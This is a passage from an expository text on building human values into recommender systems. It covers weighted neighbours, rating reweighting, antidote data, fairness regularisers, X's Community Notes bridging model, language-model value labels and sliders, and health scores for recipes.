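Suppose Ana's clicks resemble Ben's (0.8) more than Chloe's (0.4), but her values are much closer to Chloe's (0.9) than to Ben's (0.1). If α, the weight on clicks, is 1, Ben is her nearest neighbour. If α is 0.5, clicks and values count equally, and Chloe is nearest, with a similarity of 0.65 to Ben's 0.45. If Ben liked article A and Chloe liked article E, an app that used only the nearest neighbour would recommend A when α is above about 0.67 and E when it is below. Real systems combine many neighbours and give more weight to the more similar ones.

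Doting used cosine similarity for both parts to put the two numbers on the same scale. Since the scores in a value profile average zero, the cosine similarity of two profiles equals their Pearson correlation, which Dhelim and colleagues found to be the most common measure in personality-based systems.

An advantage of this version is that people can understand the value weight α. The app could put it on a slider and truthfully say that an article came from "readers who share your priorities". For a new reader who has filled in a questionnaire but clicked nothing, the app can set α to 0 until it has some behaviour to compare. It still can't recommend new articles, because no neighbour has read them.

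The method also assumes that people with similar values like articles for reasons connected to those values, but Chloe may have liked E because she knows the author. Neither this formula nor the one with W uses an article's content, so both give only a guess at the values it expresses, based on who clicked on it.

### Changing the ratings

A team can leave the model alone and edit its training data. Training usually tries to shrink a sum of squared errors, and each recorded click or rating can have its own weight in that sum:

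loss = sum of weight × (recorded rating − predicted rating)²

Suppose a reader clicked on A and then said in a survey that it was a waste of time. One option is to keep the click as a 1 but cut its weight to 0.1. The model is then penalized only slightly for getting that click wrong, so its prediction will depend mostly on everything else it has learned about the reader and the article. The other option is to replace the 1 with a 0, which is a stronger intervention because training then pushes her predicted score for A down. The evidence from X suggests giving more weight to reposts and less to replies, which is an example of the milder option.

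Some edits are meant to make recommendations fairer to creators. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, started from two well-known patterns in rating data. The first is that a few popular items get most of the ratings. In MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, about 20% of films have 65% of them. The second is that people mostly rate things they like. The researchers found that this second pattern is strongest among popular items, which gives those items a double advantage.

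They fix this by replacing each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. Suppose ten readers rate each of two articles, and a rating's percentile is the share of ratings below it plus half the share equal to it. The popular article gets eight fives and two fours, so a five is at the 60th percentile. The less popular article gets one five and nine lower ratings, so its five is at the 95th percentile. With percentiles, the model takes into account that a five is more unusual for the second article.

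This made exposure more even across six algorithms and four datasets, with negligible loss of accuracy. The method takes little computation and needs no information about readers' values. But it needs graded ratings, so it can't use a click log in which every entry is a 1. It also discards some real information, since an article with eight fives among its ten ratings may simply be very good. It does little for a new article, because the rule above puts a single rating at the 50th percentile whether it is a one or a five.

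### Antidote data

Fraudsters have long created fake accounts to push products up or down in recommendations. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, used the same technique to make recommendations less polarised or fairer. They added a small number of invented users, whose ratings they called antidote data, and left the real ratings and the algorithm unchanged.

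An invented user affects predictions for real users by changing the item vectors. For example, a model might have one latent factor and ratings from −2 (hated it) to 2 (loved it). Two readers, at +1 and −1 on that factor, rate an article 2 and −2. The best factor value for the article is 2, which predicts both ratings exactly. An invented user then rates other articles as the first reader does, so training also places this user at +1, but rates this article −2. If the readers' positions stay fixed, the best value for the article falls to 0.67. The predictions for the two real readers become 0.67 and −0.67, and their variance drops from 4 to 0.44.

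To choose the invented ratings, the software starts with arbitrary ones and trains the model on real and invented users together. It measures the target property, such as polarisation, among the real users only. It then calculates how a small change in each invented rating would affect that measure, adjusts the ratings accordingly, keeps them within the allowed range and trains again. This works for any property with a gradient, meaning that the software can calculate how small changes in the ratings affect it.

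The researchers defined polarisation as the variance of an item's predicted ratings across users, averaged over all items. They tested their method on 1,000 MovieLens users and 1,000 films. Adding ten invented users cut polarisation from 0.55 to 0.29, while the typical error on known ratings rose only from 0.80 to 0.83 stars. The top recommendation changed for 84% of users. Viewers tended to give *Patch Adams*, one of the affected films, either two stars or four. The original model exaggerated this split and predicted ratings well outside the range anyone had given. With the invented users added, the predictions formed a single peak within that range.

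This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Rastegarpanah and colleagues deliberately chose a polarised model to repair. When they trained the same algorithm with more latent factors and stronger regularisation, polarisation was only 0.2 and the error on held-out ratings was lower (0.87 against 0.90). An operator with this problem should try changing the settings before adding artificial users. It is also unclear how much polarisation is too much. Very low variance means everyone gets nearly the same predictions, and the researchers also used antidote data to increase polarisation.

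The results on fairness are more useful. The aim was to make the model about equally accurate for everyone, so the researchers measured unfairness as the variance of the error across users or groups of films. On held-out ratings, adding five invented users cut unfairness between film genres from 0.0088 to 0.0035, and predictions became more accurate in every genre. Adding twenty cut unfairness between individuals from 0.1087 to 0.0800.

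The best result for individuals came from a shortcut that computes one invented user, who gives every film either the lowest or the highest rating, and copies that user 20 times. One version of the full optimisation, with the same number of invented users, made held-out unfairness slightly worse (0.1157), presumably because it fitted the training ratings too closely. The data were also unusually dense, with 36% of the table filled in, compared with 0.3% in the Goodreads data.

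A third party would find it hard to use antidote data on a service it doesn't control, though it is possible in principle. Even the simplest shortcut requires the model's user and item vectors, which outsiders seldom have, and an outsider would also have to get fake accounts past the service's defences. For an operator, the main advantage is that antidote data doesn't require rewriting the training code.

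New articles have no antidote ratings until someone computes a new batch, and new readers benefit only through the articles' altered vectors. The method is also hard to explain to users, because an accurate answer to "why am I seeing this?" would involve ratings from made-up users.

### Penalising unfair errors

An operator who can change the training code can put the same kind of measure directly into the objective. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, did this for matrix factorisation. Their model predicts a rating as

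y = p · q + (user's average tendency) + (item's average tendency)

and training minimises

(λ/2) × (‖P‖² + ‖Q‖²) + (1/N) × Σ(y − r)² + U

In the first term, ‖P‖² and ‖Q‖² are the sums of the squared entries of all the user and item vectors, and λ sets how strongly training keeps these entries small. The second term is the average squared error over the N known ratings r. The third term, U, is a regulariser that measures unfairness between two groups.

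Their running example is a system that recommends university courses. Fewer women than men take computing courses, so the data contain few women who liked them, and the model may underestimate how much other women would like them. This can happen even if every student rates honestly and the model is never given anyone's gender, because the model learns from the most common patterns.

Yao and Huang proposed four versions of U and compared them with an older measure, non-parity. Suppose women and men who take a computing course both give it an average rating of 4.0, but the model predicts 3.5 for the women and 4.5 for the men.

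| Type of unfairness | What it compares between the groups | Result for this course |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Error, counting its direction | 1.0 |
| Absolute | Size of the error, ignoring direction | 0 |
| Underestimation | How far predictions fall short | 0.5 |
| Overestimation | How far predictions go too high | 0.5 |
| Non-parity | Average prediction | 1.0 |

For the first four, training uses the average over all courses. Non-parity is a single comparison of average predictions. The formula for value unfairness is

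U = average over courses of |(predicted − actual, women) − (predicted − actual, men)|

The choice of measure matters because the model in the table scores zero on the absolute measure, meaning perfectly fair, yet steers women away from computing and men towards it. It scores zero because it is equally wrong about both groups. Non-parity would penalise the model for predicting that women like some courses more than men do, even if they really did.

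On simulated data with 400 students and 300 courses, adding a penalty for value unfairness cut value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.245. Squared error also fell, from 0.317 to 0.130, because correcting the bias brought predictions closer to students' true preferences. When the penalty was on non-parity instead, value unfairness rose to 0.697.

The gains were much smaller on real data. In an experiment with 2,953 MovieLens users and 1,006 films, the value term reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, and the error hardly changed. The researchers had built severe imbalance into their simulation, whereas men and women in the film data rated most of the chosen genres similarly, so there was probably less unfairness for the regulariser to remove. The simulation shows that the method can work, but the film data are a better guide to how much improvement to expect when groups differ only a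 little.

Rastegarpanah and colleagues later generalised the measures to more than two groups and to individuals, and their results confirm that fairness of this kind needn't reduce accuracy. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) showed that attackers can use fake profiles to make recommendations less fair, even if the model is trained with a fairness regulariser. Yao and Huang warned that when ratings are very sparse, fairness on the training data doesn't always carry over to new predictions. This is a serious caveat for a method meant for large services, where almost all possible ratings are missing.

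The regulariser needs a group label for the users in the training data, but many services don't know their users' gender or ethnicity, or shouldn't ask. The model can make recommendations without the labels after training. The regulariser also makes training slower, taking 44 seconds instead of 13 in one of Yao and Huang's simulations. A student with no ratings gets much the same predictions as in an ordinary model, and a new course contributes nothing to U until people from both groups have rated it.

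A team could use the same method for other values if it can calculate the penalty from the model's predictions. The reading app could define U as the average of predicted score × (1 − value signal). Training would then push A's score down nine times as hard as C's, because A's value signal is 0.1 and C's is 0.9. The team could multiply U by a value weight to set how much the penalty matters relative to accuracy.

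The drawback is that the scores would no longer be forecasts of clicks alone. X's formula keeps forecasts and weights separate, so an outsider can argue about the weights alone, but a regulariser mixes the two across thousands of vectors. If A's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, nobody can tell from the trained model how much of the drop comes from policy rather than predicted clicks.

### Community Notes

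Community Notes lets X users write short notes on posts they think are misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful or not, and software uses the ratings to determine whether to show the note to everyone. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021, and Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) call it the first large-scale crowd-sourced moderation scheme. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which Meta uses instead of third-party fact-checkers.

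At first, Twitter's software recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. A like-minded group could therefore promote a note by itself. Twitter's researchers wanted notes that people with different politics would find helpful, which is an example of bridging: favouring items that people who usually disagree both approve of. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model they built. It predicts each rating (1 for helpful, 0 for unhelpful) as

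rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is in general. The two factors capture viewpoint. A rater with a positive factor tends to like notes with a positive factor and dislike those with a negative one. The model learns the factors entirely from patterns in the ratings, without anyone labeling raters as left or right. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint.

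Twitter's model has almost the same components as Yao and Huang's. Community Notes scores each note by its intercept alone, so a note has the same score for everybody, whereas a normal recommender would use the whole prediction and show each side the notes it likes. In the 2022 version, a note became "helpful" at a score of 0.40 or above and "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, and notes in between needed more ratings.

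### Why the intercept measures agreement

Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Using an intercept to explain a rating therefore adds five times the penalty of using a factor of the same size.

Suppose two notes have 20 ratings each, all helpful. Every rater has a factor of +1 or −1, and the overall mean and rater intercepts together predict 0.5 for everyone, so each note's own parameters have to account for the remaining 0.5. In the results below, the raters' parameters are held fixed and the penalty is counted once for each rating.

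| Note | Raters | Share helpful | Note intercept | Note factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 at +1 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.41 | No |
| Second | 10 at +1, 10 at −1 | 100% | 0.43 | 0 | Yes |

For the first note, either the intercept or the factor could supply the missing 0.5. The factor is penalized less, so it supplies most of it. For the second note, the factor is useless because a positive factor would raise the prediction for half of the raters and lower it for the rest, so only the intercept can account for both sides liking the note.

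The unequal penalties prevent a note from getting a high score without approval from people with different factors. If Twitter had swapped them, the first note would have an intercept of 0.41 and everyone would see it, even though nobody on the other side had rated it.

Ratings can also come from careless or malicious people, so the software fits the model twice. After the first fit, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, and people who wrote too many unhelpful notes. In the first 45 weeks of data, these filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out people who rate at random, but may also exclude sincere people with unusual views.

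X has since added to the system. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), new contributors must earn a score of 5 by rating other people's notes before they can write their own. The score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, which gives newcomers some incentive to guess what the algorithm will decide. Every note waits at least 30 minutes before it appears, according to documentation X updated in March 2025. A second model predicts whether a note would soon lose its helpful status, and can hold it back for up to three hours while more ratings arrive. X also runs several copies of the factorisation on different subsets of the data, such as ratings from countries where the programme is well established.

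### Do the notes work?

Twitter tested the notes in survey experiments by showing people misleading tweets with or without a note. In the December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note, while those who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. People also rated the bridging model's notes as more helpful than those from the other methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

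The 41% is probably too high, because Twitter used the same survey to choose the algorithm. A later survey, in April 2022, found an effect of about 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. In live experiments on Twitter, people who saw notes were also less likely to reshare the posts.

In the survey, however, the notes had no significant effect when the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate instead of whether people agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suggest that some people accept the correction but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth. This explanation is plausible, but also convenient for a company testing its own product. The evidence on resharing is more reassuring because it measures behaviour rather than answers to a particular question.

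### The cost of requiring agreement

The note intercept measures agreement, not accuracy. If ten raters at +1 find an accurate note helpful and ten at −1 reject it, the intercept is 0 and the note stays hidden. The model gives the same result whether the objectors have spotted an error or dislike the conclusion.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all 1.9 million notes written by March 2025, with 135 million ratings, and compared them with separate estimates of people's ideology in 13 countries. They found that the design itself leaves polarising content under-moderated. This happens because notes on the posts that most divide the two sides are the least likely to get approval from both, and in an election campaign those may be the posts that most need a correction.

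Bridging also gives each side something like a veto. If ten more raters at +1 mark the second note in the table unhelpful, its intercept drops from 0.43 to 0.21 and the note disappears. An organised group on one side can therefore take a note down, even though it can't easily publish one without the other side.

People have tried to manipulate note ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status within about three hours. The account behind the story asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute, found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove the appeal worked, since notes also lose their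 status when ordinary raters disagree. Judging by the arithmetic, though, it could have worked if even a few of those subscribers were contributors whom the filters let through.

The other common complaint is that notes appear too slowly. A note has to attract ratings from both sides before anyone outside the programme sees it, and by then many people may have read the post. Researchers who had analysed the notes agreed with this complaint in a comment published in December 2025 by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They added that X had responded to such criticism in November by piloting a new way of scoring notes. Some of the delay is deliberate, because X would rather show a note late than show it and then take it down. Faster ratings would help, but lowering the threshold for showing a note would let through more of the one-sided notes that the model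 is meant to stop.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also credited X for publishing the code, notes and ratings, which lets outsiders rerun the model and check why a note did or didn't appear. This makes Community Notes far easier to audit than most recommenders, although its main factor has no label and they needed outside data to interpret it.

New notes and new raters have no rating history. In the 2022 version, a note needed at least five ratings before the model would score it, and a rater's ratings didn't count until they had rated ten notes. This delay is less of a problem for a moderation system that can wait than for a news feed.

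The reading app could still use the model by treating answers to the "worth your time" survey as ratings and each article's intercept as its value signal. The app would need answers from readers with different viewpoints, but people mostly finish articles they expected to like. If only one side reads article E, its intercept will be close to 0.08, even if all of those readers were glad they read it. A service that can't get ratings from both sides can instead train a classifier to predict from the text whether an article will bridge them.

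## Adding values to content-based recommenders

A content-based recommender already describes each article with a list of attributes. Engineers can add "caring" to that list, next to "politics" and "science", and the reader's profile can record how much caring content to seek or avoid. The recommender therefore doesn't have to infer an article's values from who clicks on it, as a collaborative filter does, or wait for ratings, as Community Notes does.

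Software can label the values an article expresses before anyone has clicked on it, and a reader who sets a few sliders for her values gets a ranking based on them on her first visit. If the app's stated reason for recommending an article is that it expresses caring, she can read the article and disagree with that label.

### The score

The recommender combines the reader's value weights, w, with the article's value profile, v, using the same sum as matrix factorisation:

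score = w · v

Here, though, every entry corresponds to a named value. Suppose the reading app scores articles from 0 to 6 on each value, and a reader's weights are 1 for caring and −0.5 for achievement.

| Article | Caring | Achievement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, a profile of a charity's millionaire founder | 4 | 6 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| E, the report on a food bank | 3 | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

E has a higher value score than D, even though D expresses more caring, because D's achievement score cancels most of it. Predicted clicks are higher for D (0.5) than for E (0.3). If the app multiplies w · v by a value weight and adds the result to predicted clicks, E ranks above D when the weight is above 0.1.

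Unlike cosine similarity, this score isn't divided by the vectors' lengths, so articles that express many values at once can rank higher, and the reader may find her feed preachier than she expected. For example, if she sets five values to 0.5, an article that scores 2 on all five gets 5, while one that scores 6 on a single value gets 3.

### Nineteen values on X

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the study of value controls mentioned earlier, tested this score on X using the 19 values of Schwartz's theory. For each post, GPT-4o received the text, images and link descriptions, along with definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. It returned a score from 0 to 6 for each value.

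The researchers checked the labels against about 4,500 posts from *Whose Values?* that at least four people had rated. The model's scores differed from the human average by 0.95 points, while a single person's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The model did worse than a single person on stimulation, achievement and personal security. Doing better than one person isn't very hard, since individual ratings are noisy and a labeller can get close to an average by avoiding extreme answers. Whether people can see the values in the resulting feeds matters more.

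In the first study, 141 American users filled in the 57-item values questionnaire, and a browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feeds. The researchers then gave one of each person's strongest values a weight of 1 and set the others to 0. Each person saw the top 20 posts ranked with these weights beside the top 20 in X's own order, without labels, and said which feed contained more of the value. Each person did this four times, with a different value each time.

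People picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. The rate varied widely between values.

| Value | People tested | Feeds recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Rule conformity | 16 | 93.8% |
| Preservation of nature | 10 | 90.0% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% |
| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
| Stimulation | 18 | 66.7% |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62.0% |
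| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% |

Some of these groups are too small for the exact order to mean much, but the low scores have plausible explanations. Interpersonal conformity means avoiding upsetting people, often by not posting something. X's own feeds expressed stimulation and pleasure most strongly, so a feed ranked by stimulation looks much like the one people already have.

In the second study, 250 people each saw 19 sliders, which ran from −1 to 1, and used them to build a feed. Depending on their group, they could move at most one, two, three, four or five sliders, or as many as they liked. They then tried to tell their feed from X's, using new posts. Those who had changed one slider succeeded in 72.6% of trials, and those who had changed more than one in 61.5%. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they could tell the feeds apart in about 45% and 23% of trials,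 respectively.

The researchers found this drop in an exploratory analysis, and recognition didn't clearly fall further as people changed more sliders. They suggest that a feed is harder to judge when several values affect it. The formula applies 19 weights as exactly as it applies one, so the drop doesn't show that the ranking got worse. But people will struggle to correct a setting if they can't see what it does.

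For the 47 people who could move every slider, Kendall's tau between their value-ranked feeds and X's order averaged 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. This result alone isn't enough evidence, because a random shuffle would also average about 0. But the slider settings weren't random, which supports the conclusion. They had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's questionnaire answers.

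X's own ranking had already selected all of these posts, which limited what the sliders could do. Someone who turned up achievement saw no more of it if X had supplied no posts about achievement. A platform that applied the weights to its full pool of posts could change feeds much more. But X's ranking also selected posts likely to interest the person, so ranking everything on X by w · v alone would probably fill a feed with posts that match the reader's chosen values but cover subjects they don't follow.

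The researchers also watched 13 people use the sliders and found that some were trying to get posts on particular topics. One turned up achievement to get more posts about AI, and another turned up responsibility and equality to find research on fairness. One person cared about nature but turned it down because discussions of it on the platform tended to go badly. A recommender should therefore treat slider settings as preferences for a particular feed, not as a measure of someone's personality. Those preferences are arguably what the recommender needs anyway.

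### A library of 78 values

Nineteen values may be too few or too abstract to describe what people want. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds a larger set from six value systems. Three of these systems come from psychology, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and three from research on online platforms, including the list by Stray and colleagues.

The library of values started as a list of 145. Removing those that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content and control over the recommender, left 111. A sample of posts was then labelled, and any two values whose labels had a correlation of at least 0.6 were merged, keeping whichever came first in the list. The final library has 78 values, ranging from "a world at peace" to "adding humor".

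Alexandria is a browser extension that re-ranks a person's X feed with the same w · v formula. GPT-4o-mini scores each value as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). In a check of 12 values, the model's average error was 0.45 points, compared with 0.61 for a single human rater. It was right about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time.

In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library of 78 values to a single value system. Kolluri and colleagues then gave 44 people the full library and 213 people only one of the six systems. People with the full library used more specific values. For example, the average weight on "equality" was 0.50 among people given only the system that contains it, but 0.07 among people with the full library, who may have used "broadminded" or "care, compassion, empathy" instead.

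The researchers also infer that users need a large library of values, because at least 31.8% of people used each one. This is weak evidence. People with the full library changed about 38 values each in a session that gave them ten minutes with the feed, and few of those changes can have been carefully considered. In the slider study, people already had trouble recognising the effect of two or more values. A sensible compromise would be to start with a few broad values and let people expand the ones they care about.

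Jahanbakhsh and colleagues criticise Alexandria for leaving out which values conflict, and prefer Schwartz's circle for that reason. But their own formula doesn't use the circle. A user can set both tradition and stimulation to 1, although the two conflict, and the software adds up the points. They acknowledge that separate sliders hide some of these conflicts.

### Nutrition as an attribute

Recipe recommenders are a useful comparison because a recipe's sugar content can be measured without a language model. *Advancing Sustainability via Recommender Systems*, a 2024 survey, describes three common measures of how healthy a recipe is. The first counts how many of seven World Health Organization (WHO) nutrient ranges the recipe meets. The second uses the traffic-light system of Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA), which rates fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt as green, amber or red. The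 third is Nutri-Score, a label from A to E.

Researchers convert the traffic lights into a score from 4 (healthiest) to 12 by giving each nutrient from one point for green to three for red. A soup with three greens and a red for salt scores 6. One of the studies below counts any score under 7 as healthy, so the soup would pass, even though its salt makes it a poor choice for someone with high blood pressure. Objective measurements don't settle what is healthy for a particular person.

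Petruzzelli, Musto and colleagues (2024), in *HeASe*, describe a system that suggests a better alternative to a recipe the user names. It finds the 100 recipes whose nutrients are in the most similar proportions and that share at least one tag with the original, such as "pasta". It then ranks them by

score = 0.7 × sustainability + 0.3 × health

where sustainability depends on the water and carbon footprints of the ingredients. For 100 recipes with low sustainability, the alternatives scored on average 139% higher on sustainability and 12.7% higher on health. For 100 recipes that were already healthier than average, the gains were 20.2% and 5.5%. The small gains in health aren't surprising, since the system looks for recipes with similar nutrients in the first place.

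These percentages come from the same scores that the system ranks by, and no users took part. Some of the suggestions are sensible, such as tofu hot wings in place of a beef stir-fry. But a large percentage can mean little when the starting score is very low. For example, the system counted replacing turkey-beef kebabs with Swiss steak as a 92% improvement.

The paper also shows why the direction of an attribute's scale matters when adding it to a score. It describes its WHO score as running from 0 (very healthy) to 14 (very unhealthy), but the formula rewards high scores, and oatmeal scores higher than lamb curry. The description is probably wrong. If it were correct, the system would be promoting unhealthy food, and this would be reported as progress.

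*MORL-A2C* (Vasantlal, Zolla and Zhang, 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost when a system recommends healthier foods. The system starts from vectors learned partly from what people ate, so it isn't purely content-based. It builds a list of 20 foods one at a time, and training rewards it for choosing foods the person is known to eat and foods that share a health tag with the person. Accuracy, measured by NDCG, fell from 0.235 to 0.206, about 12%, while the health score rose from 46.1% to 69.6%.

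The health score measures the kind of tag overlap that the system was trained to produce, so the trade-off may be less good than it looks. The reward is also crude, because a food that shares one of a person's three tags gets the same reward as a food that shares all three.

User studies suggest that personalisation can work against health. In *Nudging Towards Health?*, a 2022 experiment with 600 people, participants chose healthier recipes when the recommendations weren't personalised. A profile of someone's tastes will include their taste for fat and sugar, which can offset a health attribute when the system ranks recipes.

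Besides re-ranking by such an attribute, a recommender can show it to users. In *Nudging Healthy Choices*, El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people three healthy and three less healthy recipes, all personalised. People who also saw traffic-light labels, or explanations or hashtags written by a language model, chose on average 20% more healthy recipes than people who saw nothing extra. The three additions did not differ significantly in effect, so the ordinary label worked about as well as the language model's text. The study recorded which recipe people said they would try at home, not what they cooked.

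### Profiles written in words

A slider applies the same weight to every article, but a reader might want caring in political news and not in sport. w · v can't represent that preference unless engineers add a separate attribute for each combination of value and topic. With 19 values and ten topics, that would require 190 sliders, although the reader could state the preference in one sentence.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose written preferences as a next step. Their example is a user who wants societal security and caring to count only in political posts. They leave open whether people should write freely or answer questions in an interview.

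Software could use a written profile in two ways. A language model could translate the profile into weights once, after which the app would rank articles with w · v and the reader could correct the numbers. This takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it loses the conditions that made a written profile attractive. Alternatively, the model could read the profile alongside each article and judge the match directly. This keeps the conditions, but ranking 200 candidates for each of 1,000 readers takes 200,000 judgments, and nobody can see exactly why one article ranked above another.

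The food studies give some idea of how well language models follow written criteria. In the last step of HeASe, GPT-3.5 gets the names of ten recipes and a request to balance sustainability and health. Petruzzelli and colleagues report that its choices improved the combined score by 56.1%, compared with 54.3% for the formula's first choice. This can't be right as described, because the formula's first choice by definition has the highest combined score of the ten. The 54.3% may be an average over the whole list. If so, the model did only slightly better than a random pick from the ten recipes the formula had selected.

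El Majjodi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a description of each person, including their weight category, eating goal, sleep and level of depression, and asked it to persuade that person to make or avoid a recipe. The description affected the explanation but not the ranking. In one sample explanation, GPT-3.5 recommends a 142-calorie dish of collard greens both to people with a higher body mass index and to people who want to gain weight. So a fluent, personal-sounding explanation is poor evidence that the model has used the description sensibly.

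People also find it hard to put their preferences into words, as *Compass* noted. An app that accepts written profiles should probably show readers which articles a profile would move up or down before applying it.

### Expressing a value and promoting it

A post can express a value without advancing it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues included two hand-labelled examples in their prompt, and one of them, a post about a child killed while carrying a white flag, scores 6 for caring. The label is reasonable because the post's author plainly cares, but a reader who increases the weight on caring in the hope of a gentler feed may get more reports of killings.

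The scale also doesn't distinguish between opposing a value and not expressing it. A post that attacks tolerance gets 0 for tolerance, the same as a picture of a sandwich, so a reader who gives tolerance a weight of 1 doesn't move either post below the other. A scale from −6 to 6 would fix this, using classifiers that detect whether a text is for or against a value. Replies need particular care because the software averages the scores of all the posts in a conversation. If someone sneers at a post that scores 6 for caring, the sneering reply can receive a 3.

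Labels of what a post expresses are enough if a team only wants to give people more of the content they ask for. But if it wants reading about caring to make people more caring or better off, it has to measure those effects in readers, because even better labels can't show whether they occur.

### Bias, gaming and narrow feeds

Language models tend to reflect values common in Western countries, and their labels may too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say this is hard to detect because there is no objectively correct label to compare against. Both of their studies recruited only people in the United States, so a good match with those users is weak evidence of how well the labels would work elsewhere.

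Epstein and colleagues describe a related result by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), who had language models rewrite comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads. The rewritten comments expressed conservative values less and values such as benevolence more. The result concerns writing rather than labelling, but it suggests that auditors should check whether models' labels shift values in the same direction.

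The main reply is to adjust labels to each reader. In *Whose Values?*, this brought GPT-4o's labels much closer to individual people's judgments. It should help when the people who disagree are like those who supplied the training data. It will probably help less with a community whose way of expressing respect or tradition hardly appears in the training data.

Authors can also tailor their text to the classifier. If expressing caring increases exposure, a company can add a line about community to every advertisement. In Alexandria, people gave "care, compassion, empathy" an average weight of 0.30, so the line would help the advertisement with most readers. HeASe would be even easier to fool at its last step, where the language model receives only recipe names and an author could simply rename a casserole "Healthy Casserole".

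None of these studies tested whether authors would game the labels, because the people posting didn't know anyone was re-ranking their posts. The best defence is to combine the label with something the author doesn't control, such as the share of readers who said an article was worth their time. Nutrition scores are somewhat safer because changing them means changing the listed ingredients, though a determined author can misstate those too.

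Content-based filtering already tends to show people more of the same, and value weights could add to this. Kolluri and colleagues warn of a "values-based filter bubble". Because values correlate with politics, turning up a slider for tradition also promotes conservative posts to some extent. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one person can move a value from its usual level in the population, or mixing in widely appreciated posts that express opposing values.

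Ranking by values can also broaden a feed, because two articles on quite different topics can express the same value. The person who turned up the achievement slider to find posts about AI also got posts about a motivational speaker they liked. Another thought the sliders could help them find opposing views that weren't "rage-bait". These are only two of the 13 people the researchers observed.

### The cost of labels

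The slider study required labels for 212,663 posts, or about 850 for each participant. A platform would need fewer labels per person, because it can label a post once and reuse the result for everyone who might see it. Alexandria works in the user's browser and takes five to ten seconds to re-rank about 70 posts, though much of that time is spent waiting for X to send them. It also sends the posts to an outside company, which Kolluri and colleagues say could be avoided by running a model locally.

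To save money, a service could label only the few hundred articles that candidate generation selects, but the values would then not affect that selection. A cheaper classifier trained on the large model's labels could cover the full pool, though it would make more errors.

Some items are hard to label regardless of budget. Petruzzelli and colleagues started with 214,800 usable recipes and removed more than half because they couldn't match enough of the ingredients to footprint data. *GreenFoodLens* adds environmental labels to the same recipe collection using human annotation and language models. On a live service, dropping unlabelled items would be unfair to whoever made them. Giving them a 0 isn't neutral either, since it puts them below every article that expresses a value the reader wants and above every article that expresses one she doesn't.

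## Adding values to learning-to-rank systems

A learned ranker can take latent vectors, value labels and survey predictions together as inputs. How it uses them depends on which orderings it is trained to produce and on how the software combines its predictions. Engineers can therefore add a value through the training labels, the loss or the formula that combines the predictions.

### Learning from pairs and lists

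In the earlier pairwise loss example, the model scored A at 0.9 and C at 0.6. If C is the winner, the model gave it only a σ(0.6 − 0.9) = 0.43 chance of ranking above A, so training pushes C up and A down with a force of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. If A is the winner, training pushes A up and C down with a force of 0.43. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

A listwise method trains on the whole ordering. ListNet, for example, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. It does the same with the labels and trains the model so that the first set of shares matches the second. If the scores are the predicted clicks of the five articles and the labels are their value signals, training moves A's share from 26% toward 13% and C's from 19% toward 28%.

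Many services use a simpler, pointwise method, which predicts something about each item separately and sorts by the result. Zhao, Hong and colleagues explain in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019) that YouTube's ranker works this way because comparing pairs or lists of videos while someone waits takes too long. This is a reason to avoid models that need to see several videos together, but a model trained on pairs can still score one video at a time.

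### Changing the label

The most direct way to add a value is to let survey answers decide the winner of each pair. On the five articles this reverses eight of the ten pairs. A team that doesn't want to ignore clicks can blend the two:

label = (1 − β) × click + β × survey answer

How the team codes the answers matters as much as β. Suppose β is 0.6 and a reader clicks on A, then says it was a waste of time. If "no" counts as 0, A's label is 0.4, so the model still learns to rank A above an article she never opened. If "no" counts as −1, the label is −0.2, and the model learns to rank A below the unopened article.

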